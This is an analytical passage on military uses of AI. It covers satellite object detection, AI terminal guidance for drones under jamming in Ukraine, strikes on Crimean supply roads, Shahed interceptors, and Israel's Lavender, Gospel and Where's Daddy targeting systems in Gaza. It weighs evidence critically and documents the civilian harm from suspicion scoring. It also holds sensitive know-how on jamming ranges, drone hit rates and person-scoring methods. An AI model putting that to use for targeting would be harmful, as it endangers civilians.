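A gunner needs coordinates as well as a count. *GeoSolver* (2026) found that when commercial general models drew boxes around objects in satellite images, the boxes typically overlapped the correct ones by less than 15 percent. On one test, a model trained on satellite images drew boxes that overlapped the correct ones by at least 75 percent in 68 percent of cases. The commercial models in that study, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now several generations old, so the gap has probably narrowed.

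*SQuID* (2026) reports that GPT-5 alone answered 18 percent of vehicle-counting questions correctly, compared with 51 percent for a setup that passed the counting to RemoteSAM, a specialized model. Across all kinds of object, however, GPT-5 scored 30 percent and the specialized setup 16, because the latter did worse on buildings and aircraft. People still do much better than both kinds of model on small objects. In *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Understand Small Objects?*, people averaged 85 percent and GPT-5.2, the best model, about 59.

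The threshold problem is worst in smaller general detectors that search for a named object. The best one tested in *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* found 21,408 of 86,558 objects and raised 47,058 false alarms. Another, given the names of all 80 kinds of object at once, found only 218. Its combined score was about 15 times higher when the researcher gave it only the names of objects that were in each picture, but nobody searching for a hidden vehicle has that information.

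Narrow training helps only if it matches the job. Detectors trained on aerial pictures do very well on large, distinctive objects, and *GTR* (2026) reports scores of 89.5 out of 100 for planes and 84.5 for harbors. Liezenga and colleagues, who include engineers from the arms makers Rheinmetall and Kongsberg, tested detectors with only civilian training on private footage of people and vehicles, including Soviet-designed tanks. The best scored just under 30, and under a stricter scoring rule none scored above 10 on small objects seen from the air. Further training on civilian drone pictures raised one model's score on aerial footage from 17.5 to 27.1. They concluded that training on military images is still crucial.

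Price is a smaller obstacle for general models than accuracy or speed. Al-Hamadani calculated that Gemini 2.5 Flash, at $0.00025 an image, is cheaper than a trained detector for up to about 55 million images. Ukraine offers allies more than two million hours of combat footage (Ritters, 2026, *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab*). At Gemini's price, checking one frame per second of it would cost about $1.8 million, which a defense ministry could afford. But on ordinary photographs, which suit general models better than aerial ones do, Gemini got 68.5 percent right and the trained YOLO detector got 91.2 percent.

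General models are more useful where no trained detector exists. Al-Hamadani tested YOLO, a trained detector, and Gemini, a general model, on 50 kinds of product that YOLO had never learned. YOLO scored zero and Gemini scored 52 percent. An analyst who urgently needs to find an unfamiliar launcher could start by describing it to a general model while others collect images to train a detector.

General-purpose models can also help build and run narrow systems. GPT-5.4 labeled the images used to train SIREN to recognize surrounding vegetation, and people checked every label. Claude Sonnet 4.6 can translate a plain-language question into the short program that SIREN runs, though the researchers wrote the programs for the main test themselves. In *Restrict, Don't Retrain*, DiMeola, Walter and Xiao (2026) used a general model to choose which kinds of object to look for in an aerial image and to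 locate small ones that another model had missed. Their general model ran on one consumer graphics card, so this help does not require a frontier model.

Narrow detectors can also help general models. *Efficient Few-Shot Learning in Remote Sensing* (2025) gave ChatGPT, Gemini and another general model the bounding boxes from a YOLO detector, and their errors in counting aircraft fell by 48 percent on average. The general models could then describe the scene, but they needed the detector to count accurately.

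### Snow, decoys and old footage

Conditions can affect a model's performance more than its design does. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) had a general image-and-text model name the vehicle types in three videos from Ukraine. It was right 81 percent of the time in the first video, 45 percent in the second and 88 percent in the third, and the researchers attributed the difference to video quality. The sample was only 289 pictures.

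Engineers need to know which conditions cause the errors before they can fix them, and sorting through failed pictures by hand is slow. Alblas and colleagues used one general model to group the pictures by their surroundings and another to describe each group. The method identified disturbances they had added to photographs of dogs. In pictures of military vehicles, the descriptions of different groups overlapped, and the researchers judged that the method could speed up human checking but not replace it.

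Decoys are a different problem. An inflatable howitzer is meant to look real, so a detector that labels it a howitzer has matched the picture correctly, and training on more pictures of real howitzers may not help. Evidence from other sources might help, and Delta keeps it in one place. An electronic warfare team can add a radio signal that a video analyst could not see, and a target's record shows when a unit first saw it and how often others have attacked it. Andreasen wants the US Army to test any such system against decoys, camouflage and outdated positions. The ministry's 70 percent figure does not show how well Avengers handles them.

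For other changes, such as snow or mud, Ukraine can retrain its models on a dataset that was growing by thousands of videos a day in 2025, labeled by a dedicated team, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 50,000 video streams monthly*. Militarnyi's *AI Helps Ukrainian Defense Forces Track Thousands of Enemy Targets* reports that the new data improved recognition of tanks in forests and armored carriers on dirty roads. Engineers can also alter existing images. In *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, Shuvo, Panth and Chowdhury (2026) made thermal, night-vision and obscured versions of drone images to train a small YOLO model.

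The first few hundred new examples may produce most of the improvement in accuracy. When Gupta and colleagues trained SIREN's damage classifiers on 25 labeled scenes, its average error on damaged buildings was 7.2. The error fell to 4.0 with 400 scenes and to 2.9 with all 4,627. SIREN had already learned to outline buildings from the full collection, much as a military detector would already recognize most vehicles before it was first used in winter. An army that collects and labels footage quickly could therefore restore its detector's accuracy after conditions change without training it from scratch.

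Ukraine grants access to its footage and its software separately. Its labeled archive holds 5 million frames, and the ministry argues that a private company would struggle to build an equal one. In August 2026 the UK government announced that Britain would be the first foreign partner to use the platform where developers train models on that archive. Germany signed a letter of intent in November to use and develop Delta itself, but *Germany will become the first country to receive access to Ukraine’s DELTA* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) specifies that this gives it no access to Ukrainian combat data. Germany would get the map and the means of sharing targets, but would have to find its own images to train detectors.

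## Guiding drones to their targets under jamming in Ukraine

Ukrainian crews often attack vehicles with first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that carry explosives and send live video to a pilot, who steers them into the target by radio. Russian units try to break the radio link with jammers, which broadcast a strong signal on the drone's frequencies so that the drone cannot pick out the pilot's commands. Other jammers drown out the satellite navigation signals that give a drone its position.

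CSIS describes two Russian jamming methods. Large jammers with their own generators disrupt signals over wide areas. Portable ones protect a single valuable target by jamming signals within about 200 to 300 meters of it, where the pilot most needs control. A drone flying at 90 kilometers an hour takes ten seconds to cross the last 250 meters. In that time a truck at 60 kilometers an hour moves about 170 meters, so a drone that loses contact with its pilot at the edge of the jammed zone will probably hit only a stationary target.

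Pilots miss for other reasons too. Hills and buildings block the signal, Ukrainian jammers disrupt Ukrainian drones, and the signal can lag by two or three seconds. An FPV drone does not steady itself as a consumer model does, so a tired pilot can easily crash it. Skill matters a great deal even under jamming. Operators told CSIS that missions with cheap FPV drones typically succeed only 10 to 15 percent of the time, while highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 percent.

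### Flying without the radio link

The Fourth Law's module provides terminal guidance, which means the drone doesn't need a link to the pilot over the last stretch of the flight. Once the pilot has selected a target, software on the drone finds it again in each new video frame and steers toward it.

The guidance software works only if the drone can lock on to its target before a jammer cuts it off. CSIS reports that the range for recognizing a target grew from 300 meters to an average of 1 kilometer in combat, and to 2 kilometers in the best conditions. At 300 meters the drone is already at the edge of a portable jammer's zone, but at 1 kilometer it is well outside. The software is not precise enough to choose a weak point in a tank's armor, so it may disable the tank without destroying it. Soldiers can learn to use it in 30 minutes to a day, which is useful for an army short of trained pilots.

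Terminal guidance only helps a drone that gets close enough to see its target. For longer flights, developers also use image-matching navigation. According to the defense ministry's description in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*, the drone carries satellite images of the area, and its camera films roads, rivers and the shape of the land. Software matches the footage to the stored images to work out where the drone is, without any outside signal. Fog or unbroken snow would leave the software little to match.

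A drone can fly part of its route autonomously and still need an operator to guide it to the target. According to CSIS, long-range drones must cross a belt of jamming about 60 kilometers wide along the Russian border, and some use image matching to help them follow routes of more than 1,000 waypoints. The Lyutyi, reportedly responsible for up to 80 percent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, flies parts of its route by itself, but its operator handles most of the final approach.

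Jamming would cut the drone's connection to a large model in a data center, and the model's output would arrive too late for a moving target anyway. A much bigger computer on board would drain the battery and add weight. A small model on a cheap chip can do the narrow job of following one patch of an image, or matching one image to another, many times a second.

### How good is the evidence on hit rates?

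The best-known evidence comes from CSIS's interviews, published in March 2025. According to the interviewees, the success rate was about 10 to 20 percent without autonomous navigation, which here includes terminal guidance, and 70 to 80 percent with it. Autonomous navigation also reduced the number of drones crews needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. People from several military organizations and companies agreed on these figures.

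Interviews are weaker evidence than a trial in which similar crews attack similar targets with and without the software. Some of the interviewees also made or bought the products. Makers and buyers can agree on a figure that is wrong, as the manufacturers and the Air Force did with the F-117's hit rate, which auditors found was much too high.

The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. CSIS says the software makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, but its own success-rate ranges imply 3.5 to 8 times. Compared with highly skilled pilots, the gain is only about 1.4 to 2.7 times.

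The number of drones needed per target mostly follows from the hit rate, so the two figures shouldn't count as separate evidence. If each drone has the same chance p of hitting, regardless of earlier misses, a crew needs an average of 1/p drones per hit. Needing eight or nine drones implies a hit rate of 11 to 13 percent, and a hit rate of 75 percent implies 1.3 drones per hit.

The cost of a hit is the price of one drone divided by p. The table uses an assumed price of $500 for a basic FPV drone and adds $150 for guidance. The $150 is an estimate by Max Makarchuk, head of AI at the Ukrainian government's defense technology hub Brave1, in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*. The Fourth Law's cheaper module would lower the cost slightly.

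| Case | Hit rate | Drones per hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical pilot, no guidance | 15% | 6.7 | $3,330 |
| Highly skilled pilot, no guidance | 40% | 2.5 | $1,250 |
| Guidance at the rate CSIS reports | 75% | 1.3 | $870 |
| Guidance, but only half the drones get close enough to lock on | 37.5% | 2.7 | $1,730 |

At these prices, guidance pays for itself if it raises the hit rate by 30 percent, for instance from 15 to 19.5 percent, so the software could fall far short of the reported figures and still be worth buying. Two guided drones at the reported rate would have a 94 percent chance of at least one hit. Eight ordinary ones would have a 73 percent chance, and launching them would take longer, giving the enemy more time to find the crew. These chances are too high if one jammer can stop every drone that a crew sends.

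AI guidance contributed little to the war in 2024 because so few drones had it. CSIS reports that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year and built nearly 2 million drones in total, so about one in 200 had AI. If crews had flown all of them at the hit rates in the table, the AI drones would have made about 7,500 hits and the others almost 300,000. Units may have bought more guidance modules on their own, but even several times as many AI drones would have made only a small share of the hits.

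A rough estimate for 2025 also suggests that most drones hit far less than 75 percent of the time. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* reports 819,737 successful, video-confirmed strikes by FPV and bomber drones that year. Euromaidan Press' *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine* (2025) says the military expected to receive 3 million FPV drones. Dividing the strikes by the drones gives 27 percent. Repeat strikes by bomber drones raise that figure, while drones still in storage lower it.

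### Why operators called it raw

Three months after the CSIS study, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) concluded that neither side was using AI drones at scale. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years called it "raw" and said it worked only moderately well on short-range drones. Crews struggled to get quadcopters within range, the cameras could not recognize a target from 500 meters away, and the software often lost moving vehicles. Another manufacturer said Russia had placed its jammers along the front line rather than near likely targets, so pilots struggled to stay connected to their drones after launch.

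Both accounts could be right. If the CSIS figure counts only drones that got close enough to lock on, the share of all launches that hit would be much lower, as in the last row of the table. The manufacturer's complaint about range is harder to reconcile with the 1-kilometer average that CSIS reports, though differences in cameras, software and targets could explain the gap.

Front-line units had similar complaints. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit, told Euromaidan Press that trees confused the software and that it could mistake a shining puddle for a vehicle. In one attack, his crew switched the AI on only after the first hit, because it worked best on burning targets, which pilots can find with little help.

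Some of the bad reputation came from poor products. Viktor Sakharchuk, head of the guidance company Twist Robotics, said that Ukraine first used AI-guided drones on a large scale in March 2024, but that interest had collapsed by June, after another company sold cheap kits without training and units set them up badly. Sakharchuk was talking about a competitor, but soldiers did stop paying for upgrades that disappointed them. When an attachment was expensive, many pilots preferred to buy another drone, which would make sense if the attachment raised the hit rate only a little.

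The AI's role can be hard to establish, even in a famous operation. In June 2025, Ukrainian agents hid 117 quadcopters in trucks near Russian air bases and launched them at long-range bombers. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* reports that when the signal failed, the drones' own systems took over and steered them to chosen points on the aircraft. Lyuba Shipovich, head of the Ukrainian group Dignitas, told Euromaidan Press that the AI mainly stabilized the drones and helped their operators. Operators steered the drones, so the operation is not good evidence of what terminal guidance can do by itself.

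### The cable as a rival

Fiber-optic drones solve the jamming problem without AI. The pilot's commands and the video travel through a thin cable that the drone unrolls as it flies. Wire-guided weapons are decades old. Russia began using fiber-optic drones in 2024. According to Euromaidan Press, it eventually relied on them to retake most of the territory Ukraine held in Russia's Kursk region. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, said they turned out to be "far more effective than AI-based targeting", which often failed in unusual situations.

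By April 2026, 32 percent of Ukrainian drones and 24 percent of Russian ones used fiber-optic cable, according to StrategyPage's *Ukrainian Attack Drones Outclass Russian Models* (2026). Many units evidently found the cable worth using even though it limits the drone's range and can snag or break, and the drone still needs a pilot for the whole flight.

Army Technology mentions reports that fiber-optic drones miss up to 80 percent of the time. If that is roughly right, jamming explains only part of drone misses in general, because nobody can jam the cable. Bad piloting, bad weather, faulty equipment and moving targets would explain many of the others. Terminal guidance helps with some of these problems, which may give it an advantage over the cable, but it can't make up for a faulty motor or fuse.

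### Trucks on the road to Crimea

In 2025 Shipovich said that AI targeting worked best 40 to 120 kilometers behind the front, against fixed and valuable targets such as radars. The manufacturer who called the technology raw also said that terminal guidance worked normally on fixed-wing drones, which fly farther than quadcopters. Results in 2026 fit both remarks, although many of the targets were now moving. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, says that AI targeting arrived on a large scale in 2025 for short-range quadcopters and in 2026 for fixed-wing drones. Ukrainians call attacks roughly 30 to 200 kilometers from the front "middle strike".

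A truck far behind the front is an easier target than a tank under trees. RFE/RL's *New Images Show Impact Of Ukraine 'Middle Strike' Drone Campaign* explains that supply vehicles there generally carry larger loads and have no armor. They also have to use the roads, which narrows the area a drone has to search.

The best-known weapon of the campaign is the Hornet, a small fixed-wing drone from Perennial Autonomy, a US company founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. It costs $5,000, carries a 5-kilogram warhead and has a range of up to 200 kilometers, according to the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's new middle strike drone campaign aims to strangle Russian logistics* (2026). A single unnamed defense source said in September that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than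 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). An unnamed Russian security official told the state agency TASS that most Ukrainian drones now fly to their targets on programmed routes, while some of those sent against valuable targets remain under active control. This supports only part of the claim, because flying a programmed route does not require AI.

Ten thousand Hornets would cost about $50 million. *Ukraine’s drone campaign is dismantling Russia’s military supply network* (2026), by the conflict-data group ACLED, cites a price of $2 million for a Storm Shadow cruise missile, so the same sum would buy 25. ACLED counted 361 attacks from January to June at the crossings to Crimea and along the R-280 highway, the main road from Russia to the peninsula through occupied southern Ukraine. Drones carried out nine in ten of the recorded strikes in the campaign.

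In January and February, Ukraine made 20 to 25 attacks a month, mostly on radars, air defenses and depots. Attacks rose to 46 in March and 80 in April, and those on trucks, tankers and convoys rose from 11 to 30. Attacks fell in mid-May, when Russia restricted military traffic and gave its convoys escorts. The restrictions seem to have reduced attacks for a few weeks, but they rose again in June as Ukraine also attacked bridges, railways and bypass roads.

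Counts of damaged trucks show the same trend. The Kyiv Independent reports that Tochnyi, a group that checks public footage, located 55 strikes on supply vehicles in April and 130 in May. *Supplying Crimea is turning into a nightmare* (Axe, 2026) gives 630 hits on trucks in August and 770 in September, although the trucks were by then traveling in convoys with their own air defense. Some of the rise between May and August may come from more footage or a different way of counting.

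Comparing the August count with the three-month total for Hornets gives roughly one recorded truck hit for every five Hornets launched. This ratio isn't a hit rate, because Hornets also attack other targets, other drones also hit trucks, and some strikes aren't filmed. But it doesn't support assuming that the 70 to 80 percent reported for short-range drones also applies at 100 kilometers.

*Ukrainian Drones Cut Cargo Traffic on Russia's Crimea Supply Route by 71%* (Litnarovych, 2026) reports a claim by Robert Brovdi, commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, that traffic on the R-280 fell from 3,800 to 1,100 vehicles a day in two weeks. RBC-Ukraine carried the same claim on June 9 and added that Brovdi did not call it a complete blockade.

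Brovdi has a strong incentive to choose an impressive number, but Russian traffic restrictions support the general point. The occupation governor of Kherson region restricted nonessential traffic on the road on May 21, citing Ukrainian drones. Litnarovych quotes a Russian order that banned military cargo from the highway starting June 7 and told drivers to use bypass roads. Because trucks on those roads may still arrive, though later and with less fuel, the 71 percent figure overstates the loss of supplies.

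There is less evidence of an effect on the fighting. A former drone operator told the Kyiv Independent that earlier mid-range strikes had made some Russian units cut their diesel use by up to 20 percent and move depots farther back, in some cases into Russia. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine wrapped the occupied south in three layers of drones* (2026), Tochnyi links attacks on ammunition stores to a fall in Russian artillery fire. *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), a commentary by a research intern at RSIS in Singapore, notes that May was the first month in years in which Russia lost more territory than it gained.

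That loss is weak evidence that the truck strikes worked, because Russia's advance had been slowing for several months and the attacks on trucks began in earnest only in April. Rob Lee, a specialist on the Russian military, told the Kyiv Independent that the campaign would clearly have some effect on Russia's ability to attack, but that its overall impact was still unclear. RUSI's *Ukraine’s Logistics Targeting Raises Questions for Russia’s Rear Defences* describes long delivery delays and slow Russian adaptation, but concludes that this disruption does not appear to be enough to bring Moscow to negotiate.

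Several other changes also contributed to the success of the truck strikes, alongside AI guidance. Soldiers of Ukraine's Azov Corps added Starlink satellite terminals to their Hornets, which increased the drones' range and made them harder to jam. The Kyiv Independent gives this as part of the reason for the early success. For *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways*, Farrell (2026) watched one regiment launch another mid-range drone, the Zozulia, which operators anywhere in Ukraine fly over satellite internet. At these distances, a satellite link is an alternative to AI guidance for resisting jamming, as fiber-optic cable is near the front.

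Earlier strikes had also weakened Russian air defenses, which ACLED considers a condition for the whole campaign, and the government gave the most effective units another $113 million. The drones were cheap enough to send every day. Many Hornets had a link and used it, so RSIS goes too far when it says AI-guided drones are immune to jamming because they need no link. Terminal guidance probably helped drones with a good link hit moving trucks and helped them finish an attack if the link failed, but the counts do not show how many hits it added.

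### Interceptors against Shaheds

Russia attacks Ukrainian cities and power stations with Shaheds, long-range attack drones of Iranian design. Ukraine used to stop them mostly with machine guns, jamming and occasional missiles. In August 2025 it began to widely deploy interceptors, which are small, fast drones that a pilot flies into a Shahed. According to The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s Interceptor Drone Innovations Swatting Down Thousands Of Russian Shaheds*, some interceptors cost about $1,000, compared with more than $5 million for a US Patriot missile.

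New York Times reporter Maria Varenikova described a test of the P1-SUN Long, an AI version of SkyFall's interceptor drone, in an article that JL (2026) reposted as *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier*. The pilot flew toward a replica Shahed, which the software detected first and marked with a green square. When the shape was clear, the pilot told the interceptor to follow it, let go of the controls, and then gave a final order to strike. SkyFall had trained the system on more than 10,000 videos of interceptions. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine unveils long-range AI interceptor drone, NYT reports* (2026) gives its detection range as up to 800 meters.

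SkyFall credited AI with dozens of hits on Shaheds between November 2025 and June 2026, at most about 5 percent of the thousands of interceptions overall. The Insider (2026) reports that interceptor drones were shooting down as many as 45 percent of their targets. Nearly all of that success must be due to human pilots, cheap airframes and the information about where to fly.

AI could matter more as the number of skilled pilots becomes the limit on drone interceptions. SkyFall says it can make 50,000 interceptors a month and that training enough skilled pilots is the bigger challenge. Each pilot now handles one mission at a time, so software that let one person supervise several would ease the shortage. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) reports a combat test near Kharkiv in which an interceptor automated 95 percent of the engagement and destroyed a Shahed. This was one successful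 test, and the 95 percent figure is not a success rate.

Russia responded with faster drones. *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch, 2026) reports that nearly half of Russia's new jet-powered drones got through at the start of summer, and that Ukraine then raised its interception rate against them from between 50 and 60 percent to nearly 80 percent. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026) counts 6,421 Russian drones in November, of which about 44 percent were jet-powered and 5,284 were shot down. These figures cover the combined effect of guns, missiles, jamming and interceptors of every kind, so they show that the defense recovered but not that AI was responsible.

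### How long each lead lasted

Russia used machine vision on its drones before Ukraine did. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russia's Lancet-3 attack drone began using it in mid to late 2023. The early version was unreliable. In one video, a Lancet locks on to an armored vehicle, then turns away at the last moment and hits a pile of debris. Ukraine demonstrated its own machine-vision drones in March 2024.

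In May 2025, Russian developers started serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on a target its operator has chosen. That month a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist described Russian drones flying in groups of up to six, which reportedly navigate by terrain and choose targets without an operator's approval. Russia was launching 30 to 50 a day, apparently as tests. In June a Shahed with a camera, a machine-vision module and direct radio control appeared, according to Euromaidan Press' *How to annihilate 500 drones in one night when gunpowder runs low*.

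Russia was attacking supply roads with drones before Ukraine's 2026 campaign. The Institute for the Study of War reported that in the summer of 2025, Russian drones were hitting two or three Ukrainian vehicles a day on one highway near Pokrovsk, and that soldiers had to carry supplies in on foot. Ukraine's campaign reached much farther behind the front line.

| Method | First side to use it widely or in combat | The other side |
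|---|---|---|
| Machine-vision lock-on | Russia, mid to late 2023 | Ukraine, March 2024 |
| Fiber-optic control | Russia, mid-2024 | Ukraine, still catching up in June 2025, with a larger share by April 2026 |
| Regular drone attacks on supply roads | Russia, by summer 2025 | Ukraine, spring 2026, at longer range |
| Interceptors against long-range drones | Ukraine, August 2025 | Russia, Upyr-PVO in November 2026 |

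The last entry comes from Militarnyi's *Russians Begin Using Upyr-PVO Drones to Intercept Ukrainian Long-Range UAVs* (2026). The dates are approximate, and a first combat use does not mean thousands of drones were in service. Still, neither side had sole use of any of these methods for much more than about two years, and some leads lasted only months.

The campaign against supply roads is the strongest case for a gain that lasted through 2026. Russia tried road closures, escorts, bypasses, pontoon bridges and convoys with air defense. It also painted vehicles with zebra stripes, which experts say are meant to confuse computer vision. Its defense minister promised a new layered air defense system by November, according to Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026). At the end of that month, *Ukraine doubles hits on Russian missile launchers, ramping up mid-range strikes*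 (Livingstone, 2026) reported that the attacks were still growing. Eight months is a long time in this war, but Farrell's warning in September that the advantage was "not set in stone" still applies, because the advantage depends on weak air defenses and a satellite link as well as on guidance. Supplying Crimea has also become harder for reasons unrelated to AI drones, including a cruise missile strike that brought down the Kerch road bridge in November (Belderson, 2026, *The Under Reported War Issue 57*).

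Terminal guidance is still in use on short-range drones after a poor start in 2024, but Russia has it too, and many crews on both sides control their drones by cable instead. An army now needs terminal guidance to keep up with its enemy, but having it is not an advantage. CSIS says an enemy can copy drone hardware within weeks, while encryption makes the software slower to copy.

Training data may be harder to copy. The drone specialist David Hambling, cited by Forces News, argues that Russia has nothing to match Ukraine's store of drone video, which amounted to 228 years of footage in 2024. In mid-2025 Russia was still drafting plans for a network to combine its drone and satellite data, while Ukraine already had one, called Delta. The footage and the network may help Ukraine retrain its small models faster when Russia changes its paint, decoys or flight patterns. Russia has still fielded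 machine-vision drones of its own.

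## Selecting people and buildings to bomb in Gaza

Drone crews in Ukraine mostly look for things a camera can recognize, such as trucks and howitzers. In Gaza, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) also wanted to know which of about 2.3 million residents belonged to an armed group and which buildings those people used. Images rarely show this, so the IDF searched phone records, messages and other surveillance data. After Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages on October 7, 2023, the IDF used software to help choose targets for the bombing that followed.

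Much of the public evidence comes from two investigations by the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. *'A mass assassination factory'* (November 2023) drew on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence services. *'Lavender'* (April 2024), reposted by Transcend Media Service, drew on six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with the systems.

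### Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends sites to bomb. These include military sites, tunnels, the homes of suspected militants, and what the army calls "power targets", such as high-rises and public buildings. Intelligence sources told +972 that the army bombs power targets mainly to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas.

Lavender gives almost every person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Where's Daddy tracks the phones of people already marked as targets and alerts an officer when one of them seems to have come home.

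The officers described using the systems together. Lavender marked a man, and an officer added his name to the tracking list. When the alert came, the officer nominated the house for bombing, subject to an estimate of how many civilians would die. Intelligence veterans who spoke to the London Review of Books in 2024 confirmed that the army used all three systems widely in Gaza.

### How a suspicion score works

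Human Rights Watch (2024) found the best public description of the method in a February 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The officer described a tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or one based on the same technology.

The method is called positive-unlabeled learning. It starts with a list of people whom the army already considers militants. Everyone else is unlabeled. Most of them are civilians, but some are militants the army doesn't know about. For each person, the software collects features such as contacts, movements and changes of phone. A training program finds combinations of features that are more common among people on the list, and the resulting model scores everyone else by how closely they match. Officers choose the score above which a person becomes a possible target.

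A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then head of Unit 8200, describes features that could raise a person's score in such a system, including being in a chat group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

In the simplest version of the method, the score follows from this formula:

m = s / c

Here s is the share of people with a certain profile who are already on the list, c is the share of all militants who are on the list, and m is the share of people with that profile who are militants. If the list contains 20 percent of all militants and 10 percent of the people with that profile, then half the people with that profile are militants, including those the army has not yet identified.

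The formula works only if the list is a random sample of all militants. Lavender's exact formula is secret, but its list was probably far from random. A senior officer identified as B. said Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, and these were the people Lavender was supposed to find. Someone who worked with the team that trained the system said the list also included civil defense workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. A model trained on rescue workers' calls will tend to mark other people who communicate like them.

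War also changes the data behind these features. Airstrikes and evacuation orders had displaced 1.7 million people within Gaza by late November 2023, and many had lost, lent or replaced their phones. According to the London Review of Books, people connected to Hamas's military wing had thrown away their phones and gone underground. If Lavender relied on features like those in Sariel's book, the war would have made many civilians look more suspicious and many militants harder to find.

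None of these jobs needs a language model. Lavender's scoring can work on a table of numbers with one row per person, and Human Rights Watch thinks Gospel probably uses the same method, though less is known about Gospel. Where's Daddy could work without any AI, by comparing a phone's location with a home address, although the London Review of Books describes all three as machine-learning systems. Unit 8200 first used its system for finding militants in May 2021, about 18 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Language software may have helped prepare the data, since the systems also search transcripts of calls and messages.

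### What a 10 percent error rate means

The four best-known figures about these systems come from different people and measure different things.

| Figure | Who gave it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 37,000 people | Four intelligence officers | People Lavender had marked at its peak |
| 10 percent error | Officers describing an internal check | Share of a random sample of several hundred marked people whom Lavender had wrongly linked to Hamas |
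| 20 seconds | One senior officer, B. | His own check of each junior target, mainly to confirm that the person was male |
| 100 targets a day, against 50 a year | Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff | New targets per day in May 2021, compared with some earlier years |

If the error rate applied to the whole list of 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them did not belong to an armed group. The sample had only 300 people, so the true error rate could plausibly have been from 7 to 13 percent, or about 2,400 to 5,000 people on the list.

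The error rate may also have been higher when the list was longest. The army checked the sample about two weeks into the war, but B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked people with lower scores. Those people match the known militants less closely, so a larger share of them are likely to be civilians. If, hypothetically, 10 percent of the names on a list of 20,000 were wrong, and officers lowered the threshold to add 17,000 names of which 25 percent were wrong, the error rate for the whole list would rise to about 17 percent, or 6,250 people.

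Lavender's error rate may have been higher than 10 percent. +972 reported an Israeli estimate of about 30,000 Hamas members in Gaza. If 90 percent of the 37,000 people on Lavender's list were militants, that would be 33,300 people, more than the estimated total. Members of Islamic Jihad could account for the difference, or the estimate could be wrong. But if the two groups had only 30,000 militants combined, at least 7,000 people on the list were not militants.

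Most people in Gaza are civilians, so even a 10 percent error rate would require a very selective system. To achieve that rate, Lavender could wrongly mark only about one civilian in 600. If it wrongly marked one in 100, its list would contain more than 22,000 civilians.

The army's rules on civilian deaths also endangered civilians. Two officers said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed strikes that would kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. In 100 strikes on marked men, a 10 percent error rate would mean attacking 10 men by mistake, while the limit would allow up to 1,500 to 2,000 other deaths. That was a maximum and not an average, but it shows that the limit could lead to far more deaths than the errors. An error-free Lavender would have prevented a tenth of those strikes, whereas a limit of zero would have prevented almost every strike on a home with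 a family inside. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the US-led campaign against the Islamic State group, said that the limit there was typically zero when the target was a low-level commander.

The officers said the army dropped most human checks to save time. At 20 seconds each, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At an hour each, the checks would take 37,000 hours, but the army's targeting division has hundreds of staff, and 300 people could finish in about 12 ten-hour days. An hour may be too short for a proper investigation, and not everyone in the division could do one. Still, a shortage of staff doesn't fully explain the 20-second checks.

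Correctly identifying a militant did not mean the bomb would hit him. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or someone else. Another officer described a man who was at home at 8 p.m. but had moved his family elsewhere by the time the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. Two other families with children were in the building.

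The estimate of civilian deaths was also rough. According to the officers, software took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighborhood's residents who had left. If half had left, it counted five people in a house where ten had lived. That may be right on average but wrong for almost every house, because some families leave together and others take in relatives. One officer recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it.

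### What the military says

The Guardian published its own story using accounts from the same officers, which +972 had shared with it, according to Fortune (2024). The two stories therefore don't independently confirm each other. The IDF told the Guardian that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. It said analysts must independently verify each target, and commanders must weigh each strike's expected military advantage against the expected harm to civilians.

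The claim that no such AI system exists is hard to reconcile with the presentation by Unit 8200's head of AI. His slides showed software learning from known Hamas operatives and rating other Palestinians by their similarity to them. He said his team ranked the results and set a threshold, but that people made the final decisions, which fits the IDF's description of human review.

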